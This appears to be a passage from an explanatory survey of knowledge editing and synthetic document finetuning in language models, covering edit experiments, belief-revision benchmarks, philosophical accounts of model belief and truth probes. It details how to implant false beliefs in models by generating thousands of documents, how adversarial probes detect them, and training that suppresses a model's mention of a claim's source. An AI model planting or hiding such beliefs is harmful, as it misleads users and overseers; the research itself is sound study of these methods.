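Hase and colleagues generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts. For each fact, they included ten plain sentences, at least six of which named the right object. They arranged ten relations in five pairs so that, for example, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation, and their place of birth affected their likely citizenship. Other sentences labelled claims true or false, or used "and", "or" and "not". A transformer with 83 million parameters trained on this corpus learned more than 90% of the facts.

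The researchers then tested 5,000 edits, each made by finetuning a rank-one change to the model's feed-forward matrices for 40 steps, a method very similar to ROME. The table covers the edits for which the ideal agent also changed its answer about a related property, such as a person's occupation after an edit to the person's university.

| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
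| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The related property of the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The related property, for another subject | 98% | 98% |

One edit changed the university of a woman named Grace Stone Coates. The ideal agent then changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not. Every edit in this group should have changed the related answer, so a model that kept all its old answers would score close to zero. The 1% therefore indicates that the edits had almost no effect on the related facts, rather than that they damaged them. Across all 5,000 edits, including those that should have left the related answer alone, accuracy on the related answers fell from 93% to 76%.

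The model's probabilities also broke basic rules of logic. The probability it gave to a claim should equal the probability it gave to "true" after the claim and the word "is". Across all the edits, the two differed by 0.40 on average before editing and 0.52 after. Errors involving "not", "and" and "or" were already large and hardly changed. The model had memorized sentences with these words but doesn't appear to have learned what they mean.

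### What so small a model can show

Hase and colleagues could measure exactly how far an edit fails to spread because they knew every sentence in their model's training data. Their experiment can't show that larger models behave the same way. They acknowledge that larger models have logical skills theirs lacks, and that editing might work better on them.

The ideal agent also had the advantage of being told which properties depend on which, while the model had to discover this from the text. A model can learn Coates's university and her occupation as separate facts, as Abe did, and still reproduce the corpus well.

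The standard is also open to question. The ideal agent infers Coates's occupation by pooling what it has read about everyone who attended each university, and gives no special weight to sentences about Coates herself. That suits this artificial world, where the university determines how often each occupation appears in the sentences about a person. In the real world, someone who had read several times that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. The 1% result is therefore a failure to match one reasonable Bayesian agent, and other Bayesian agents would have changed their belief about her occupation less.

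### Tests on larger models

Later tests suggest that a larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. *ChainEdit* (2025) tested edited models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to larger ones such as Llama-3-8B, on facts that follow from the edits by logical rules. Scores were often below 20%, and size made little difference. When the researchers used the rules to derive the related facts and edited those in as well, MEMIT's score on Llama-3-8B rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. In the Norvik case, this would mean adding "Rey signs Norvik's annual report" as a second edit. The improvement doesn't show that the model has learned to revise its beliefs, because the inferences come from the rules, whereas a rational agent would draw them itself.

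*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and Hamada M., 2026) also derived consequences from rules. Models edited with methods including ROME and finetuning scored up to 24% lower on these consequences than on the edited facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) used a simpler check on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, and the test prompt is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edited model still continues with "English", it has probably learned to produce that word after her name rather than to accept a claim about her.

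Models revise their beliefs better when the new information is in the prompt. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) gave models a piece of evidence, such as a taste for novels by social observers, and measured how it changed the relative probability of two options, such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. They compared this change with the one that Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own probabilities. Larger models matched the required change more closely (agreement had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count). However, every model changed its probabilities too little, and the largest, with almost 15 billion parameters, made only about half the required change.

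Other evidence from prompts is mixed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and became less confident when given irrelevant evidence, which a Bayesian agent would ignore. Filbry and colleagues found in October 2026 that models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, modern models calculated exact probabilities in an invented world of protein classes and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities even on problems with no exact solution.

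Current models can therefore revise beliefs quite well by working through the evidence, but a weight edit doesn't make them do this. Hase and colleagues suggest a reason. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and training on human preferences uses a fixed set of judgements, so neither requires a model to take in new information over time. A few training steps that make "Tomas Rey" more probable after "Norvik's chief executive is" are just more next-word prediction, and there is little reason for them to trigger whatever ability the model has to revise its beliefs. The paper does cite some hopeful evidence that models sometimes learn more during finetuning from sources that have proved informative.

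### Does a model have beliefs to revise?

Treating knowledge editing as belief revision assumes that a language model has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) starts from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If a man falsely believes that he is head chef at a French restaurant, his belief is defective for that reason alone, but there is nothing wrong with him merely imagining it.

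By this standard, they argue, a model that has only been through pretraining has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. The purpose of those states is to help predict text, and a false state that does this well still serves that purpose. Such a model is *arational*, like a toaster, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. Training that rewards true answers can give the states a new purpose, and they may then count as beliefs. A model with contradictory beliefs would be *irrational*, because the norms would apply to it and it would violate them. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they think is true, which may not tie the states closely enough to truth.

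Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the inference from what a system is trained for to how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because it is useful. A model trained only to predict text could do the same. Imran and colleagues' results give this some support, because all their models had only been pretrained and still shifted in roughly the direction Bayes' theorem required.

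Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like state inside a model, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state usually marks true statements as true on subjects the model should know about.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when the same claim is reworded.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
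- Use: the model relies on it to produce its answers.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a program has found a model's beliefs. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined programs that read truth or falsehood from a model's internal states with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, so the programs had probably detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. To test whether the model uses such a state, a researcher could alter the one that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain.

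Neither account requires the edit itself to be rational. Hofweber and colleagues describe it as an external modification rather than the model's response to evidence. But if the model aims at truth, its beliefs should still be coherent afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must change in an orderly way over time, and hesitate to demand this while a model's weights are changing. On both accounts, then, the fair test of an edited model is whether its current answers are coherent with one another.

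Hofweber and Hase worked on both papers, and the argument in one complicates how to interpret the experiment in the other. The 83-million-parameter model had only been pretrained, on deliberately noisy text. By Hofweber and colleagues' criterion it most likely had no beliefs, so its failure to match a Bayesian agent wasn't irrational. The experiment still shows that the edits didn't produce the answers a user would want.

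Even if a model has beliefs, it is unclear whether an engineer should change their strength in the model's output probabilities or in the confidence it states. Hofweber and colleagues measure credence by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of agreeing by the combined probability of agreeing and disagreeing. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.1 and evasive replies 0.6, its credence is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. But Hase and colleagues point out that a model can also express doubt in words. It might answer "Tomas Rey, I am 80% sure of it" with probability 1. An edit that sets the probability of "Tomas Rey" to 95% would then make the name slightly less likely, and could leave the stated 80% unchanged.

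### Who is at fault when an edit doesn't spread

If a model is like an agent with one set of beliefs, it should be able to connect Rey's appointment with the annual report. If it can't, either the model is bad at keeping its beliefs coherent or the edit changed the model's answer without changing the underlying belief. The next section covers attempts to measure how deep such a change goes.

On another view, a model simulates the many people whose writing it learned from and has no beliefs of its own. An edit containing only "Norvik's chief executive is Tomas Rey" doesn't specify whose beliefs should change. A model continuing a news story from January should still name Lind, as should one writing in the voice of a former employee who hasn't heard the news. Some apparent failures would be accurate simulation, and others would result from edit requests that omit the context. Training for truthful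 answers weakens this view, but Hase and colleagues say nobody knows by how much.

If a model is instead like a database, it has no aims, and the people who build and maintain it are responsible for any inconsistency, such as listing Rey in one place and Lind in another. An engineer would have to enter each consequence of an edit separately, much as *ChainEdit* does with its rules. Pinter and Elhadad go further and advise keeping facts in an actual database outside the model.

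A failed edit doesn't show which of these views is right. Hase and colleagues note that the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to reproduce the text it learned from. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating the last two by pretraining models on text whose consistency researchers control, which isn't possible with existing commercial models. A simpler check can help show whether the editing method is at fault. The tester puts the new fact in the prompt of the unedited model and asks who signs Norvik's annual report. If the model answers "Rey" there but "Lind" after a weight edit, it can draw the inference, so the edit is the more likely cause. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, models applied facts in the prompt to related questions more reliably than edited facts, so the editing methods probably caused at least some of those failures.

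## Whether a model believes an implanted fact

Researchers developed synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to change a model's beliefs and not just its answers. It trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers have tested it mainly on false claims.

Making a model believe something false can have practical uses. A safety researcher might plant a belief that leads a misbehaving model to reveal its misbehavior, or replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with plausible errors. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated both uses in simple settings. Neither helps much if the model repeats the false claim when asked about it but otherwise acts on what it knew before.

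### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined the method and measured how deep the implanted beliefs went. One of their false claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To implant it in Llama 3.3 70B, they took these steps:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and possible consequences.
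2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then specific ideas for each kind.
3. The language model wrote the documents, at about 500 tokens each, then criticized and revised them.
4. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both measures make the finetuned model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
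5. They finetuned Llama to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, much as in pretraining.

Finetuning on a single prompt has to do no more than make "450" more probable after a phrase such as "Bake the cake at". SDF trains the model on about 20 million tokens in which the temperature comes up in many contexts. To test whether this variety matters, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse when the model had to use the claim in another context.

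The long description also includes details that a fact triple omits. For Norvik, it could state that Lind was in charge until March, that she kept her board seat, and that Rey now signs the annual report.

The documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though the least plausible claims needed more. Generating 10,000 documents for each of the 506,035 entries in WikiBigEdit would cost about $2 million at the lower price, not including training. SDF is therefore better suited to a few important facts than to routine updates.

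### Three signs of belief

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They look for three signs:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that concern it only indirectly.
- Robustness: the model keeps the claim when it reflects on it or when somebody argues against it.
- Internal representation: the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, are similar for the claim and for true statements.

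Researchers tested whether the cake claim generalized by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget task is the least directly related to the claim, because baking temperature affects the budget only by changing how long ovens last.

Three tests checked whether the model's belief in the implanted claim was robust. In the first, the model was told that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, it was asked to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

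They used 24 false claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

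The cake claim counts as egregious. For comparison, the researchers also implanted each claim with the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts, and with AlphaEdit, which limits weight changes to directions in which other stored keys have only small components.

Prompting and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) both made models use most of the implanted claims in related tasks, though less often when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models kept all but the least plausible ones. In debates with Claude, the SDF models often tried to persuade Claude that Claude was wrong.

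More reasoning before answering made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one published example, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F. Across the claims, the model switched between the implanted claim and the true one while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This may be a limit of current reasoning models, since developers have had little reason to train them to question their own beliefs.

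The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one short object with another. The researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits, and some sentences fitted that format badly. However, making many more edits per claim did not reliably help.

The scoring may also make SDF look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. An automated judge decided whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Suppose 40 of 100 responses fit the false claim of 450°F, 10 fit the true figure of 350°F and 50 are ambiguous. The belief rate is then 40 out of 50, or 80%, although the model visibly used the false claim in only 40% of its responses.

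### Truth probes

A linear truth probe is a simple program that estimates from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. To build one, a researcher runs the model on statements known to be true or false and records the activations at one layer. Wang and colleagues used 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. They then subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

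w = μ_true − μ_false

For a new statement with activations h, the probe computes the dot product w·h and classifies the statement as true if it exceeds a threshold. Their probe was about 95% accurate on statements about cities and the sizes of numbers, so it had learned more than how to recognize good translations. Slocum and colleagues fitted their probes by logistic regression, another way to find w.

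A probe built from ordinary statements can miss other differences between implanted falsehoods and true statements. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with true statements at (3, 1) and ordinary falsehoods at (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0), the two groups score 6 and 2, and a threshold of 4 lies halfway between them. If finetuning has moved an implanted falsehood to (3, 0), it also scores 6, so the probe classifies it as true even though its second coordinate differs from that of true statements.

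| Statement | Activations | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 6 | 5 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Implanted falsehood | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 |

The standard probe gives the implanted falsehood the same score as a truth. An adversarial probe is a harder test because it also trains on implanted falsehoods. It can therefore find a direction such as (1, 2), which separates both ordinary and implanted falsehoods from the truth with a single threshold. It fails only if no direction separates them, as when the implanted falsehood and the truth both lie at (3, 1).

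After either prompting or SDF, the standard probe classified most false claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most egregious claims. Passing this probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief, because prompted models often dropped the same claims when challenged. Adding the instruction to distrust recent finetuning lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for SDF claims.

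For the adversarial test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted truths so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing material from synthetic documents. The probes still identified most of the false claims, missing only the SDF claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

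The model may still believe a claim that the adversarial probe detects. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and one of the probes seems to have relied partly on features related to how unusual something is. It also relied on features for hypothetical scenarios, which are more consistent with disbelief.

### Why some claims don't take

Wang and colleagues found that models could accept a claim in one context and reject it in another. After SDF, Claude 3.5 Haiku used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of that law and the inverse square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. Belief in implanted claims, as measured by this test, fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

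Slocum and colleagues could predict much of SDF's success from the model's behaviour before finetuning. The probability that the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility on a scale from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

Documents implanted beliefs equally well whether they quoted well-known institutions, invented ones or none. A notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false reduced belief only in egregious claims. When asked, models easily recognized from the notice that the documents were false, but they still absorbed the contents during training.

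A Bayesian agent would take the source into account, but SDF seems to depend much more on how clearly and consistently the documents repeat a claim. The researchers did prevent belief by finetuning a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to *pretend* that the claim was true. Without the prompt, the model no longer held the claim.

### How far a claim spreads

Later work found less evidence that an implanted claim changes a model's other beliefs. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, used SDF to implant information about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes shifted on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Finetuning on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect a practical task. The subjects were matters of opinion,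 so the result doesn't directly contradict the findings on cakes and gravity.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found a similar problem with larger models. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models that recalled implanted facts when asked but ignored them when performing a task. For example, a model taught that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not use that fact when rewriting code. The researchers worked mainly with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and also used Kimi K2.5.

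They got better results by writing documents that resembled the task, such as ones about regulators' requirements for that kind of code. But success on a task is then weaker evidence of generality, because the connection was already in the training data. They also left out the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages, so that the model would bring up the claim more readily. Slocum and colleagues had added both because models trained with SDF without them mentioned the claim where it wasn't relevant. One model trained on a false claim about an ALS drug called Relyvrio brought up the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Norvik's engineers would face the same choice between a model that sometimes leaves Rey out when he is relevant and one that mentions him too often.

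SDF can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether items were real or fictional, including famous fictional places and items the researchers had invented, such as a substance called orrenite. Models finetuned on a single false claim lost much of the original model's ability to tell the difference. Their scores on three standard tests of general ability hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the loss.

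Evidence on model size is mixed. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that belief stayed level or rose with size. They also finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations and got the strongest results in the largest. Højmark and Scheurer did not repeat the belief-depth tests on their 2026 models, but found that SDF reduced general performance. Between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses trailed off into gibberish, while Kimi K2.5 had almost no such failures. Sutradhar and Roger repeated many of the tests with 25 claims, but mainly on Qwen3-8B. They warn that more capable models may be harder to convince.

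### Belief or pretence

The tests may be the weakest part of this research, because a model that plays along with a claim can give the same answers as one that believes it. Slocum and colleagues checked for this by telling an ordinary model to pretend that each false claim was true. It scored well on direct questions and multiple-choice tests, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. SDF models did better under scrutiny, which suggests that they weren't simply pretending. But a model that treated the request for scrutiny as part of the pretense would also pass this check.

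*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether a model believes a fact implanted by SDF is no easier than checking any of its other beliefs. The researcher knows which claim the documents contained, but still has to rule out role-play and find out whether the belief persists across contexts.

A stronger objection is that a model may have no single belief, only a collection of belief-like tendencies, and different prompts may bring out different ones. Haiku tended to use the inverse cube law of gravity in calculations and to reject it in comparisons, and on this view there is no further fact about which law it believed. Wang and colleagues come close to this view. They define belief loosely as behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts, and say it is uncertain whether models have beliefs in a meaningful sense.

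If this is right, a belief score is an average over whichever contexts the tester chose, and a different choice could rank the methods differently. People are inconsistent too, and we still say they believe things. But the objection is a good reason for testers to check the behaviour that matters for the intended use. A company that wants Rey's name on its contracts should test the model on contracts, regardless of the probe's result.

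The problem becomes worse when developers train a model on the test. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. They finetuned it on documents about many claims, putting the relevant claim before each document. They measured how often the model acted on a new claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the rate on several tests, but they caution that the model might have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt.

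They therefore also used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate the model's activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared strongly when the original model processed a false claim, but hardly at all in the trained model. An SDF model showed the same lack of doubt about its own implanted claim, but still registered other false claims as false. This supports the behavioural results, though a missing signal of disbelief is not quite the same as belief.

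### Do true corrections take as well?

A model that deeply believes cakes should be baked at 450°F has become less accurate. It may still be consistent, since its recipes, oven code and budgets all reflect the same temperature, and its developers have shown that they can update it. Belief depth depends on how the claim was implanted, how plausible the model found it, and the model itself, but it does not show whether the claim is true.

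There is little evidence on whether models come to believe true corrections as readily as plausible falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims by the same procedure, but as controls for the adversarial probe rather than to compare belief in truths and falsehoods. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes EntiGraph, which turns real source documents into a larger body of synthetic text. Training on that text taught a model facts about the sources, even when a fairly weak model had written it. In a sample of 150 sentences, about half were subjective, and almost all the others were accurate. Synthetic text can therefore teach true information, but this information was new to the model, so training did not have to replace a false belief.

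The link between plausibility and success suggests that some truths may be harder to implant than falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events from after the knowledge cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024. Many were surprising, so the original model tended to find the false version more plausible. If plausibility matters as much for truths as for falsehoods, the true version of such events would be harder to implant. But once implanted, a true claim has an advantage, because it agrees with the documents and search results the model is later given.

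To settle the question, a researcher could implant true and false claims that the original model finds equally plausible, then run the same tests on both. A test of updates would also need to check that the model still treats the old fact as true of the past. On the standard probe, SDF made the original fact register as false, which is the right result when the old claim was always wrong. But after an update about Norvik, the model should still treat "Lind ran Norvik in January" as true.
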